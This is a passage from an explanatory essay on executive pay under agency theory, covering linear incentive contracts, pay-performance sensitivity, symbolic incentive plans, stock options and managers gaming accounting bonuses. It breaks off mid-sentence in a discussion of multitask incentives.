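The contracts in the 1979 analysis can be complicated, because the pay for each result depends on exactly how likely that result is under hard work and under coasting. In practice companies use simple rules, such as a salary plus a share of the profit. Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered a justification for such rules in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987). They considered an agent who can adjust her effort over time as she sees how things are going. If she gets a bonus for passing a target, she may stop trying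 once she has passed it, whereas earning the same amount from each extra dollar of profit gives her the same reason to work every day. Under their assumptions, which include an attitude to risk that doesn't change as she gets richer, the best contract is linear, with a fixed salary plus a constant share of the total profit.

This result allows a simple model of how large the share should be. Let the result be

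x = e + noise,

where *e* is the manager's effort, measured by what it adds on average, and the noise averages zero and has variance *v*. Variance measures how widely the noise spreads around its average. Her pay is

s + bx,

where *s* is her salary and *b* is her share. Effort costs her *ce*²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last, and *c* measures how quickly it gets harder. The number *r* measures how much she dislikes risk. Since she gets a fraction *b* of the noise, her pay has variance *b*²*v*, and bearing this risk is as bad for her as losing *rb*²*v*/2 for certain.

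The contract is then worth this much to her:

s + be − ce²/2 − rb²v/2.

She chooses the effort that makes this as large as possible. One more unit of effort brings her *b* and costs her *ce*, so she stops when the two are equal, which gives

e = b/c.

Her salary and the risk don't affect this choice. The salary matters only for whether she takes the job, and shareholders will set it just high enough that she does. It has to cover whatever the rest of the contract costs her, so the shareholders end up paying for her effort and for the risk she bears. What they have left, before subtracting the amount she could earn elsewhere, is

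e − ce²/2 − rb²v/2.

Substituting *e* = *b*/*c* turns this into

b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²v/2.

Raising *b* slightly adds 1/*c* in value and costs *b*/*c* in harder effort and *rbv* in risk. The best share is the one where these balance, so 1/*c* = *b*/*c* + *rbv*, or

**b = 1/(1 + rcv).**

If the result has no noise, *v* is zero and *b* is 1, so the manager should keep every extra dollar. She should also keep every extra dollar if she doesn't mind risk. Her share falls as the result becomes noisier and as she dislikes risk more. It also falls as extra effort becomes harder for her, because a larger share then leads to little extra work.

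If *c* = 1 and *rv* = 3, with money measured in millions of dollars, the formula gives *b* = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

| Manager's share (b) | Value her effort adds | Cost of her effort | Cost of the risk | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.500 | −1.000 |

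With a quarter share, the manager adds 250,000 dollars, of which 125,000 is left after paying her for the work and the risk. With a half share, she works twice as hard, but the extra pay she needs for the risk uses up the whole gain. With the full share, as when the shop owner rents out his shop, the net loss is a million dollars.

If shareholders could see her effort, they would pay her a fixed amount to work at *e* = 1 and have 0.5 left. That is 0.375 more than they have left when they can't see it, and this difference is the agency cost. About a quarter of it is the cost of the risk she bears, and the rest is the value lost from worthwhile work she doesn't do.

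In the model, boards also gain from a better measure of performance. Suppose two-thirds of the variance comes from the stock market as a whole, and the board removes it by basing the manager's pay on how the company does relative to others. Then *rv* falls from 3 to 1, the best share rises to 0.5, and the amount left doubles to 0.25.

A manager who owns a fixed fraction of the company's stock has this kind of contract, with *b* as the fraction. An option doesn't, because it pays nothing below its exercise price. The linear model is therefore an argument for shares, though Jensen and Meckling could see a use for options with over-cautious managers. The model also assumes that *x* captures everything shareholders care about, an assumption Holmström and Milgrom later dropped in their work on managers with several duties.

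### 3.25 dollars in every 1,000

By the 1980s, economists had begun to compare this theory with what companies paid. Early studies showed that pay rose when a company did well. Murphy later recalled that his co-author Jensen accepted that the relationship was statistically significant but kept asking whether it was large enough to give anyone a meaningful incentive. Together they devised the pay-performance sensitivity, which measures how many dollars a chief executive's wealth changes when shareholders' wealth changes by $1,000. It was meant to work like the founder's ownership share in the 1976 paper, but to include all the ways an executive's wealth rises or falls with the company's.

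*Performance Pay and Top Management Incentives* (1990) estimated how much a chief executive's wealth changed for every 1,000 dollars' change in shareholder wealth, mainly using *Forbes* surveys of executive pay from 1974 to 1986. The estimate combined year-to-year changes in salary and bonus, changes in the value of the executive's stock and options, and an allowance for the chance that poor results would cost her the job. It came to 3.25 dollars for a typical chief executive, the equivalent of owning about a third of one percent of the company. Such an executive would lose 3,250 dollars if the company wasted a million dollars on a jet. Most of the 3.25 dollars came from stock that executives owned rather than from pay or the threat of dismissal, and the fraction of the company that chief executives owned had fallen over the previous fifty years.

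Jensen and Murphy concluded that this was too little for agency theory to explain. They suggested that politics was responsible, because boards feared angering the press, employees and politicians if a successful executive became very rich. *CEO Incentives: It's Not How Much You Pay, But How* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990), an article for managers, recommended that chief executives own substantial amounts of stock, that cash pay include large rewards for outstanding results and real penalties for poor ones, and that boards be readier to dismiss executives who do badly.

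Other economists replied that a low figure might be what the theory predicts. The manager in the worked example, who should have a quarter share, runs a fairly small business. If her company were ten times larger and its value rose and fell by the same percentages, the swings in dollars would be ten times as large and their variance a hundred times as large, so *rcv* would be 300 instead of 3. The best share would then be 1/301, or about 3.32 dollars per 1,000. The closeness to Jensen and Murphy's figure means little, because the starting numbers are invented. But the example shows that risk and size together can reduce the best share from a quarter to about a third of one percent without any political pressure.

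The reply is weak in assuming that her effort adds the same number of dollars in the larger company. If she runs a company ten times the size, her good decisions may well be worth ten times as much. In the model, that extra value exactly offsets the extra noise, so the best share stays at 0.25. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the effects of a chief executive's decisions grow with the company, as with a bad merger that can cost a tenth of its value, or stay the same in dollars, as with the purchase of a jet.

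This distinction also matters for judging the 3.25 dollars. In a company worth 10 billion dollars, a merger that destroys a tenth of its value costs the typical executive 3.25 million, which is a good reason to avoid it. The jet costs her only 3,250, which is too little to deter her. She would need to own 15 percent of the company, or 1.5 billion dollars of stock, before she gave up the jet, and shareholders can't afford to give her that much. For that kind of decision, they have to rely on the audits and rules that Jensen and Meckling put alongside incentive pay.

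In *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, Hall and Liebman (1997) disputed the impression that pay hardly followed performance. They attributed it to two earlier findings. A chief executive's wealth rose by only about 3.25 dollars for every 1,000 dollars shareholders gained, and a 10 percent rise in a company's value increased the chief executive's salary and bonus by only about 1 percent. Using fifteen years of data on the largest American companies, Hall and Liebman also counted changes in the value of the stock and options that executives already held. They found that the response of pay to performance, measured in percentages, was about 30 times as large as in earlier estimates that left those holdings out.

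Hall and Liebman's result is compatible with Jensen and Murphy's 3.25 dollars, which already included stock and options, because the two measure incentives against different things. Suppose a chief executive earns 1 million dollars a year in salary and bonus, and her company, worth 2 billion, rises in value by 10 percent. On the salary-and-bonus estimate she gains 10,000 dollars. At 3.25 dollars per 1,000 she gains 650,000, which is a tiny part of the shareholders' 200 million but more than half a year's pay. Jensen and Murphy compared her gain with the shareholders', which is the right comparison for the jet, while Hall and Liebman compared it with her pay, which is a better guide to whether she will notice it.

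Hall and Liebman also found that incentives had grown stronger. Between 1980 and 1994, average direct pay for chief executives in their sample, including new option grants, rose by 209 percent. Pay-performance sensitivity rose by a factor of between two and nearly seven, depending on the measure, because boards granted more options and executives' stock became more valuable. According to a later summary of the article for managers, substantial stock ownership and the greater threat of dismissal had largely come about, while cash pay that penalised poor results had "proved more elusive".

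## What happened when companies began to say that pay aligns interests?

Companies told shareholders that pay tied executives to them long before "alignment" became the usual word. Such statements go back at least to Du Pont's annual report for 1932, from which Holden quotes the phrase "mutuality of interest". In 1976 Jensen and Meckling wrote of identifying managers' interests with those of shareholders. In 1988 Alcoa, the aluminium producer, told shareholders that a new pay plan would increase executives' "personal financial identification with interests of the Company's stockholders". The same year, the economists Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny wrote of a "convergence of interests" between shareholders and managers who own stock.

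None of these phrases contains the word "align". By 1994, Westphal and Zajac (1994) could use "alignment between CEO and shareholder interests" in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* as an expression readers would already know. The evidence for the idea in company documents starts in 1932, but the evidence for the word starts only in the 1990s. Economists and pay consultants had probably been using the word for some time before then.

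### Why did managers start to talk like shareholders?

For much of the twentieth century, the managers of large American companies presented themselves as neutral experts who balanced the claims of shareholders, workers and the public. *The End of Managerial Ideology* (Englander and Kaufman, 2004) calls this creed technocratic. Companies had adopted stock options in the 1950s, largely for tax reasons. The options lost their appeal when the stock market stagnated, and their share of the top executive's after-tax pay fell from 36 percent in 1955–63 to 12 percent in 1970–73.

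In the 1980s, investors began to buy companies against their managers' wishes. Some finance professors used agency theory to defend these takeovers, arguing that managers had been wasting shareholders' money on expansion. The Business Roundtable, a lobby of the chief executives of the largest companies, responded with the older language of duty to all of a company's constituencies, which it had used in a 1981 statement. In October 1989 its spokesman Andrew Sigler told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should trust managers because they served everyone with a stake in the company.

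Within months the takeover boom had collapsed. Pension funds, led by the California Public Employees' Retirement System, now put pressure on companies. They held too much stock to sell easily and wanted more say over boards. In 1997 the Roundtable issued a new statement on corporate governance. Englander and Kaufman read it to mean that managers now owed a duty to shareholders alone.

Englander and Kaufman think that managers adopted the language of their critics because it had become profitable. Agency theorists had accused managers of serving themselves, but their remedy was to give managers stock, and from 1993 the stock market rose at a historic rate. Managers had also been losing ground to financiers and entrepreneurs. In 1983, professionals, managers and administrators headed 62 percent of the richest one percent of American households, and by 1992 only 29 percent. Motives are hard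 to prove, and most of the chief executives' papers and the business associations' archives remained closed, so Englander and Kaufman offer their account as a plausible story.

### Two reasons for the same plan

Proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, give better evidence of what companies said. Zajac and Westphal (1995), in *Accounting for the Explanations of CEO Compensation*, studied fifteen years of them to see how companies explained new long-term incentive plans. Unlike ordinary stock options, these plans set targets, usually over three to six years, and pay executives in stock or cash if the company meets them.

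Companies gave two main explanations for their plans. The first, which Zajac and Westphal called the human resource explanation, was that the plan would help to keep scarce talent. The second, the agency explanation, was that the plan tied executives to shareholders' interests. The human resource explanation was more common early in the period, but the agency explanation became the most common for plans adopted in the 1980s. More than 90 percent of the companies that explained their plans gave one or both of these explanations and no others.

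Zajac and Westphal found that companies giving the agency explanation had not adopted different incentives from the rest. In the standard model, a contract has to both motivate the manager and keep her from leaving, so a company could truthfully give either explanation for the same plan. But if the plans were alike, the change in what companies said is no evidence that they changed how they paid people.

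Westphal and Zajac had already found, in a 1994 study that followed 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades, that a substantial number adopted long-term incentive plans but used them little or not at all. This was especially common in companies with powerful chief executives or poor past results. Early adopters tended to use their plans, while later adopters seem to have been more interested in appearing to have dealt with the problem.

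### How did investors react to unused plans?

*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examines whether investors noticed when plans went unused, with data on 408 large and medium-sized American companies from 1982 to 1992. Between 1985 and 1991 these companies adopted 197 new long-term incentive plans. In 95 cases the company announced grants under the plan, worth 26 percent of the chief executive's total pay on average. In the other 102 cases it announced none, and no company that began without grants made any in the later years Westphal and Zajac checked.

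Three students then read the proxy statements and recorded whether each contained an agency explanation. They agreed 95 percent of the time, and found such an explanation in 49 percent of the statements.

Westphal and Zajac measured investors' reactions with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected without it. If a company's shares rise by 3 percent on the day it mails its proxy statement, while shares with similar exposure to the market rise by 1 percent, the excess return is 2 percentage points. The table gives the average excess return, in percent, for each group of companies.

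| Period around the mailing date | Used plan, agency explanation (44) | Unused plan, agency explanation (53) | Used plan, no agency explanation (51) | Unused plan, no agency explanation (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before and day of mailing | 2.15 | 2.83 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| 5 days before to 5 days after | 2.31 | 2.44 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 5 days before to 25 days after | 2.19 | 2.04 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
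| 5 days before to 385 days after | 2.31 | 2.53 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

On average, shares rose whether or not the company used its plan, and rose more when it gave an agency explanation. For a company worth 2 billion dollars, an excess return of 2.83 percent is about 57 million dollars, and one of 1.37 percent is about 27 million. Westphal and Zajac found no significant excess return among companies that offered only a different explanation.

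### What can the share price show?

The comparison between used and unused plans is the most useful part of the study. Earlier researchers had found that share prices usually rose when companies adopted long-term incentive plans, and took this as a sign that the plans would reduce agency costs. But a plan under which nobody receives anything cannot change how anyone works. If investors reacted the same way to both kinds, their reaction doesn't show whether the plans that companies did use were any good. They may have been, but an event study of announcements doesn't measure how executives later behaved.

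It is harder to show that the words themselves raised share prices. Companies chose their own explanations, and those that wrote about shareholders' interests may have differed in other ways that investors liked. Proxy statements also contain other news, such as who is standing for the board. Westphal and Zajac controlled for earlier pay, the board's independence and the year of adoption, and still found a larger reaction to plans with an agency explanation, but they could control only for differences they had measured.

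The share price may also have risen because investors misjudged the plan, not because the wording fooled them. An investor who read about a new plan without grants might reasonably, but wrongly, have expected grants the following year. If so, the gain should have faded once the next proxy statement arrived, but Westphal and Zajac found that it was still there more than a year later. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because much else happens to a company in a year.

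The statistics also leave some doubt. Westphal and Zajac print a standard deviation beside each average, 0.80 for the 2.83 percent and 0.89 for the 1.37 percent. To test whether an average differs from zero, they divide it by its standard deviation, as if that figure measured the uncertainty of the average itself. If it did, the gap of 1.46 points between the averages would have an uncertainty of about 1.2 points, and chance could easily have produced it. Yet they report that the gap is highly significant, with test values of 8.69 or more. Getting such values requires treating the same figures as the spread among individual companies and adjusting for the size of each group.

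The two readings are incompatible, and the second is hard to believe for the longest period. It would mean that most companies' excess returns over more than a year fell within about one point of their group's average, but share prices vary far more than that. Some of the averages are also inconsistent. Westphal and Zajac give the 31-day return for all 197 plans as 0.96 percent, but the four groups in the table average about 1.4 percent. The result has the same direction in all four periods and in their regressions, so there may well be a real effect, but its size is much less certain than reporting it to two decimal places implies.

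### Fewer changes to the board

Westphal and Zajac also asked what the plans did for chief executives. Large investors at the time wanted boards to be more independent, with more directors from outside the company and different people serving as chief executive and chair.

Companies that had adopted a plan in the previous three years were less likely to make these changes. According to the study's estimates, a company with an unused plan had less than half the odds of separating the two jobs in a given year as a company without a new plan, and about one-seventh the odds if it had also given an agency explanation. Unused plans without an agency explanation had no statistically clear effect. The pattern was similar for outside directors, and the effect was stronger where institutions such as pension funds owned more of the stock.

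In agency theory, it can make sense to monitor a manager less once her pay gives her a reason to do what the owner wants. The shop owner who pays his manager 40 percent of the profit has less need to telephone at closing time to check on her. A company that makes grants under its incentive plan could therefore defend leaving its board unchanged, but a company that never makes a grant cannot use this defense because it has added no incentive.

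Westphal and Zajac think that announcing the plan relieved the pressure for reform. But powerful chief executives may have both left the plans unused and blocked changes to the board, in which case the plan itself may have had little influence. Their 1994 study makes this plausible, since unused plans were most common where the chief executive was powerful. The 1998 estimates adjust for how much control the board had beforehand, measured partly by the stock that outside directors owned and how many directors had joined after the chief executive. These measures capture formal power better than a chief executive's personal influence over the directors.

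### Who used the language of alignment?

Until 1992, companies could choose whether to explain their pay plans. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, began requiring them to compare executives' pay and the company's performance with an industry benchmark and to estimate the value of top executives' options. The directors on the compensation committee, which sets executives' pay, had to report how they judged performance. The rules were meant to let shareholders check whether pay followed results, and they also gave every company a yearly occasion to justify what it paid.

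Wade, Porac and Pollock (1997), in *Worth, words, and the justification of executive pay*, studied how the compensation committees of large American companies in the S&P 500 used such occasions. Companies with concentrated and active outside owners were more likely to discuss the alignment of managers' and shareholders' interests, as one would expect if they were answering the people who had demanded it. Companies with both scattered shareholders and a large base salary for the chief executive were also more likely to discuss it. Base salary is the part of pay that least links an executive's payoff to the shareholders', because it stays the same when the share price falls.

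The committees were also selective about evidence. At companies with high accounting profits, they emphasised profits and played down share returns. They also said less about the share price when it was volatile. A shareholder who relied on the committee's report would therefore tend to see the measure that made the pay look best.

*Pay for Talk* (Shin and You, 2017) found that chief executives who used more of the language of shareholder value also received higher pay, based on letters to shareholders from 334 American companies. The relationship was stronger where shareholders were more active. Shin and You suggest that boards think better of executives who express accepted views about whom a company should serve. But the better-paid executives may also have worked for companies that already cared more about the share price, or had more skilled advisers to write their letters. Shin and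 You counted a broader set of expressions than statements about aligned pay, so their result is only indirect evidence about such statements.

Proxy statements have since grown long enough for some researchers to study their length. In *Hidden in plain sight* (April 2026), Burduli and Kramer examined 7,786 annual discussions of executive pay from S&P 1500 companies, covering 2011 to 2018. They had a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarise each discussion, and they treated the reduction in length as padding. By this measure, a 10,000-word text with a 2,000-word summary would be 80 percent padding.

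Companies with more padding tended to pay their chief executives more than company size and other economic characteristics could explain. Burduli and Kramer suggest that long disclosures may help hide excessive pay, though they accept that lawyers and regulators also make documents longer. They did not find that padding depended on whether the chief executive chaired the board or on how many women served on it. Although they didn't count statements about alignment, their findings give a reason to doubt that longer explanations leave shareholders better informed.

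### The million-dollar rule

In 1993 Congress tried to restrain executive pay through the tax system. Companies can normally deduct staff pay from their taxable profit. Section 162(m) of the tax code removed this deduction for pay above $1 million a year to each of a company's top executives, usually the five best paid. It exempted pay that depended on performance, and Congress counted gains from stock options as performance pay.

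Suppose a company pays its chief executive a salary of 2 million dollars and its profits are taxed at 35 percent, the main rate at the time. The first million reduces its tax bill by 350,000 dollars, so it costs the company 650,000. The second million does not reduce the bill, so it costs the full million. If the chief executive instead earns the second million by exercising ordinary options, the company can deduct it, so it also costs 650,000. The rule made large salaries more expensive without changing the cost of options.

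Englander and Kaufman say that the 1993 act triggered the wide adoption of stock options. But Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, estimated that companies shifted only a little pay from salary to forms that depended on performance. They found no evidence that the rule achieved its purpose of lowering total pay.

The timing favours Hall and Liebman, because options had already been growing for a decade by 1993. By Englander and Kaufman's own figures, top executives received options worth about 80 percent of their salaries in 1982 and 173 percent in 1993. For chief executives, the figure reached 636 percent in 2000, so growth did speed up after 1993. The tax rule may have contributed, but so did a rising stock market, which made each option more valuable.

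### From 11 billion dollars to 119 billion

*The Trouble with Stock Options* (Hall and Murphy, 2003) estimates that option grants by S&P 500 companies grew from 11 billion dollars in 1992 to 119 billion in 2000, then fell to 71 billion by 2002, after share prices had fallen. These amounts are in 2002 dollars and are the options' estimated value on the day of the grant, not what employees eventually made from them. Because data were missing for some companies, Hall and Murphy multiplied the average grant by 500 to estimate the totals.

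Chief executives' average pay rose from 3.5 million dollars in 1992 to 14.7 million in 2000, and the part paid in options rose from about 800,000 dollars to nearly 7.2 million. According to *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, 82 percent of S&P 500 companies already granted options to their top executives in 1992, and 97 percent did so in 1998. Most of the growth in executives' options therefore came from larger grants.

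But executives received only a small part of the options. In 2002, chief executives got 4.2 percent of the value of all the options that S&P 500 companies granted, the next four executives got 5.3 percent, and people below them got the other 90.5 percent. The number of American employees who held options rose from about one million in 1992 to between seven and ten million in 2000. In computer, internet and telecommunications companies, the average employee below the top five executives received options worth nearly $27,000 in 2000.

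The argument for aligning interests doesn't easily extend to these employees. A chief executive who avoids a bad merger can change the share price, but an engineer or a salesman usually can't. Suppose an employee has options on a thousandth of one percent of the company's shares, and her extra work adds 10,000 dollars to the company's value. Even if each option gains as much value as a share, she gains 10 cents.

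Options were also an expensive way to pay employees. An employee already depends on the company for her wages and can't sell her options, so she can't spread her risk over many companies as an outside investor can. Hall and Murphy calculated that employees would value newly granted options at only about half of what they cost the company. Paying in cash would be cheaper unless the options made employees work harder or stay longer.

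Hall and Murphy say companies granted so many options because boards thought they were nearly free. Under an accounting rule from 1972, a company recorded the cost of an option as the difference between the share price and the exercise price on the day of the grant. If both prices were 50 dollars, the recorded cost was zero, although an outside investor would have paid a good deal for the same option. The company also paid out no cash. The rule made the exact date of a grant important, which later mattered in the backdating cases.

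It also discouraged options that reward executives only for doing better than other companies. The exercise price of such an option moves with the market instead of being fixed on the day of the grant, so the company would have had to record a cost. Ordinary options did not reduce reported profits.

In the early 1990s the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, set out to make companies count stock options as an expense. The Business Roundtable campaigned against the change. In 1995 the board settled for recommending it, and companies that declined only had to disclose the cost in a footnote. Only a handful followed the recommendation until late 2002. By early 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, more than a hundred had chosen to follow it.

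## How do managers game a bonus?

Executives who received stock usually also received a yearly cash bonus. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, cites a survey in which 90 percent of the thousand largest American manufacturers paid a bonus based on accounting profit in 1980. In 1978 the median bonus was 52 percent of salary.

These bonuses usually had a threshold, a level of profit below which nobody got a bonus. Some also had a cap, above which further profit added nothing. Standard Oil of California's plan for 1980 let the directors set aside 2 percent of any profit above 6 percent of the capital invested in the company. With capital of 10 billion dollars, the threshold would have been 600 million, and a profit of 1 billion would have put 8 million into the bonus fund. Gulf Oil had a similar threshold but capped the fund at 10 percent of the dividends the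 company paid. Healy points out that such a cap gives managers who have reached it a reason to pay larger dividends.

### Moving profit from one year to another

Suppose a manager receives 10 percent of any profit between 100 and 150. Her company earns 90 this year and will earn 110 next year, so her bonus is nothing this year and 1 next year. If she moves 30 of this year's profit into next year's accounts, the company will report 60 and then 140, and her bonus next year will be 4. The company's total profit over the two years is still 200.

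| True profit in the two years | Bonus | Reported profit after a shift | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 110 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 60, 140 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| 170, 120 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 150, 140 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| 120, 130 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 140, 110 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Profit below 100 or above 150 adds nothing to the manager's bonus, but she earns a tenth of any profit between 100 and 150, so she wants to shift profit into that range. In the last row, both years' profits are already in the range, so shifting gets her nothing.

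Many plans also pay a lump sum for reaching the threshold, which can reverse the direction of the shift. If this plan paid an extra 3 for reaching 100, she would earn 4 in total on profits of 95 and 110. Pulling 5 of profit forward from next year would make the profits 100 and 105, and she would earn 3 and 3.5, or 6.5 in total.

She can do this because profit is not the same as cash. A company may record a sale before the customer pays, and it spreads the cost of a machine over the years it expects to use it. Accountants call the gap between profit and the cash from operations "accruals". Accounting rules fix some accruals and leave others to the manager's judgement. She can hurry or delay deliveries in the last week of the year, choose how fast to write off equipment, or decide how much of the factory's overheads to include in the value of unsold stock. When a manager deliberately makes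 a bad year worse so that later years will look better, accountants say the company is "taking a bath".

### Did the accounts show it?

Healy tested whether companies' accruals followed this pattern. He began with the 250 largest American industrial companies in 1980 and kept the 94 whose bonus formulas he could reconstruct from proxy statements. Most of the others paid bonuses too, but did not publish the details. This gave him 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980, and the plan had a cap in 447 of them. For each company-year he worked out whether profit had fallen below the threshold, whether the company had passed the cap, or neither. He expected accruals to push profit down in the first two cases and up in the third.

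For plans with both a threshold and a cap, accruals that lowered profit were significantly more common below the threshold and above the cap than between them, as Healy expected. Across all the plans, changes in inventory raised profit relative to cash in 80 percent of the years between the limits, 59 percent of those below the threshold and 69 percent of those above the cap. For plans with only a threshold, the evidence was mixed. Accruals averaged −3.7 percent of the company's assets in the years below it and −1.6 percent in the others, as Healy expected, but they were negative about equally often in both groups.

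Healy saw a problem with the years below the threshold. Suppose two companies each take in 102 in cash, the threshold is 100, and neither manager is gaming the bonus. Damp ruins some of the first company's stock, so it subtracts 5 and reports a profit of 97. The second has no such loss and reports 102. Healy's method puts the first company below the threshold, where its negative accrual looks like a manager taking a bath. A group selected for low reported profit will contain many negative accruals even if every manager is honest.

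A similar problem affects the cap. A sudden rise in demand empties the warehouse and brings in cash, which can carry a company past its cap with an unplanned negative inventory accrual. Healy had a better test here, comparing companies past their caps with uncapped companies that had similar cash flows. The companies past their caps had lower accruals in nine of ten comparisons. Companies that had not yet reached their caps had higher accruals than the uncapped ones, also in nine of ten. It's hard to see why a surge in demand would produce that reversal.

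In 1995, accounting researchers with access to companies' confidential bonus records also found that managers held profit down once they had earned the maximum bonus. They did not find baths below the threshold, and concluded that Healy's method had probably produced the ones he found. A separate study that year found that managers facing a profit below the threshold tended to push it up, as if to even out the bad year. The second row of the table therefore has good support, but researchers have had trouble finding the behavior in the first row in the averages, although the arithmetic is just as simple. The formula leaves out the risk that a manager who reports a terrible year may lose her job.

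### The last weeks of the fiscal year

Salespeople often have similar contracts, with an annual quota and extra pay for passing it. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for the effect in the sales of American manufacturers. A company's fiscal year, the twelve months its accounts cover, need not end in December, so the effects of contracts can be separated from those of Christmas and the weather. Allowing for the ordinary business cycle, Oyer found that sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. Prices also varied with the fiscal year.

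Salespeople could produce this year-end bulge by offering discounts in the last month to pull in orders from the next year. They could also produce it by working harder as the deadline approached, which is presumably what the quota is for. Sales totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two. Later research on individual salespeople suggests that lump-sum bonuses mainly make them work harder, so the bulge is not all gaming.

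Michael Jensen was certain that gaming a bonus does harm. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a maker of heavy equipment whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time for their bonuses. They then finished the machines in a warehouse near the customer, at considerable extra cost. Jensen also watched the managers of a durable-goods company announce in September that prices would rise by 10 percent on 2 January, to get customers to order early. By November they were clearly going to miss the target anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history.

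Chrysler had a similar problem with its dealers in 2001. Each dealer had a monthly sales target. A dealer who sold less than about 75 percent of it got no bonus. Selling up to 99 percent earned 150 dollars a car, reaching the target earned 250 dollars a car, and passing 110 percent earned 500. Suppose a dealer with a target of 100 expects to sell 90 cars in April and 100 in May. He would get 13,500 dollars for April and 25,000 for May, a total of 38,500. If he persuades 20 of the April customers to wait until May, he gets nothing for April but 60,000 for the 120 cars he sells in May. Even if five of those customers buy a Ford instead, he gets 57,500.

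In April 2001 Chrysler's sales fell by 18 percent, while the industry's fell by about 10 percent. Chrysler's chief executive blamed the bonus programme, saying that dealers who feared missing their targets had ordered fewer cars. Jensen infers from the bonus payments that dealers also put sales off until May, though one dealer quoted at the time mentioned only cautious ordering. Chrysler soon gave its dealers two more months to make up a missed target.

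### Paying people to lie

Targets also affect what people say before the year begins. A manager who will earn a bonus for beating her budget wants a low budget, like the factory manager who hides his capacity from the planner. Her superiors know this and raise whatever figure she gives them, so nobody has a reason to state the true one. According to Jensen, a sales vice-president at a large beverage company deliberately underpredicted demand for a holiday season so he could easily beat the forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product.

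Jensen's remedy is to make pay rise and fall in a straight line with profit, with no threshold, lump sum or cap. If the manager in the table gained or lost 10 percent of the difference between profit and 100, true profits of 90 and 110 would bring her −1 and +1, and reported profits of 60 and 140 would bring her −4 and +4. The total is zero either way, so shifting profit would gain her nothing except perhaps a little interest. Holmström and Milgrom had recommended linear pay in 1987 because it keeps the incentive to work the same every day, while Jensen recommends it to encourage honest reporting.

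A straight-line bonus plan is hard to put into practice. The bonus has to go below zero, which means taking money from managers after a bad year or holding back some of their salary in advance. The company must also avoid raising the target after a good year, since managers who expect this will hide some of their profit. Jensen concedes that a straight line doesn't prevent falsification, because any plan that pays more for higher profit rewards managers for inventing profit.

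Nor do all targets reward low forecasts. A NASA teaching example notes that a bonus contract can make it worthwhile for a manager both to submit an honest budget and to work hard afterwards. One plan with this property pays 10 percent of the profit she forecasts, plus 5 percent of anything above the forecast, minus 15 percent of any shortfall. If she knows that she can make 100, then

- a forecast of 80 pays 8 + 1 = 9,
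- a forecast of 100 pays 10,
- a forecast of 120 pays 12 − 3 = 9.

Under this kind of bonus plan, a manager who isn't sure what result she will achieve does best to forecast the figure she thinks she is as likely to miss as to beat. The plan is incentive compatible in Hurwicz's sense, and economists studied a Soviet version in the 1970s. It loses this property if a high forecast this year brings her harsher terms next year.

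Jensen probably overstates the harm that targets do. He guesses that fixing such schemes could raise productivity by 50 to 100 percent where they are in use, but his estimate rests mainly on the records that one worker, Donald Roy, kept in one machine shop and published in 1952. Jensen also quotes a review of more than 500 studies of goal-setting, about 90 percent of which found that goals improved performance, by an average of 16 percent in real organisations. He replies that few of those studies could have detected gaming. A laboratory experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues did look for it. Among people who had narrowly missed the mark, 14.8 percent overstated their results when told only to do their best, 34.8 percent when they had a goal, and 48 percent when they were also paid for meeting it. Even a target with no money attached therefore tempts people to lie, and paying bonuses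 on a straight line would not fix that. Jensen admits that nobody has good statistics on whether the gains from targets exceed the losses.

### Duties that nobody can measure

A manager who moves profit between years may leave the company about as well off as before. A bonus can do more damage if it changes which parts of her job she does.

Suppose the hardware shop's manager has two duties, selling and looking after customers. The shop needs both, so the value of her day to the owner is the product of the hours she gives to each. She is content to work ten hours for her salary and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she splits them evenly, as the owner asks, and produces 5 × 5 = 25. The owner can measure sales but not how well she looks after customers, and he now adds a bonus for sales. Only selling earns her the extra money, so she spends all her time on it. She also works longer, until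 the bonus for another hour no longer makes up for her tiredness. If that happens at fourteen hours, she produces 14 × 0 = 0.

A smaller bonus would not help. It might cut her day at the shop from fourteen hours to eleven, but she would still spend all of it selling.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyse this kind of situation, now known as multitasking, in a model that AI researchers later took up. They show that a flat salary is best when three conditions hold:

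- the duty that nobody can measure is essential, so that the work is worthless without it,
- time spent on one duty is as tiring as time spent on the other, so the agent will move her hours to whichever pays more,
- and she will do some work without a bonus.

The result holds even if the owner can measure sales perfectly and the manager doesn't mind risk. In the models of the 1970s and 1980s, a bonus was weak only because the measure was noisy or the manager was cautious. Here it is weak because a strong bonus on sales would lead the manager to neglect the rest of the job.

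When the two duties compete less directly, the theory recommends a smaller bonus instead of none. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured duty adds to the owner's value. Let *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each duty gets harder as she does more of it, and *C*₁₂ how much harder each one becomes when she does more of the other. With *r* and *v* standing for risk aversion and variance as before, the best bonus rate is

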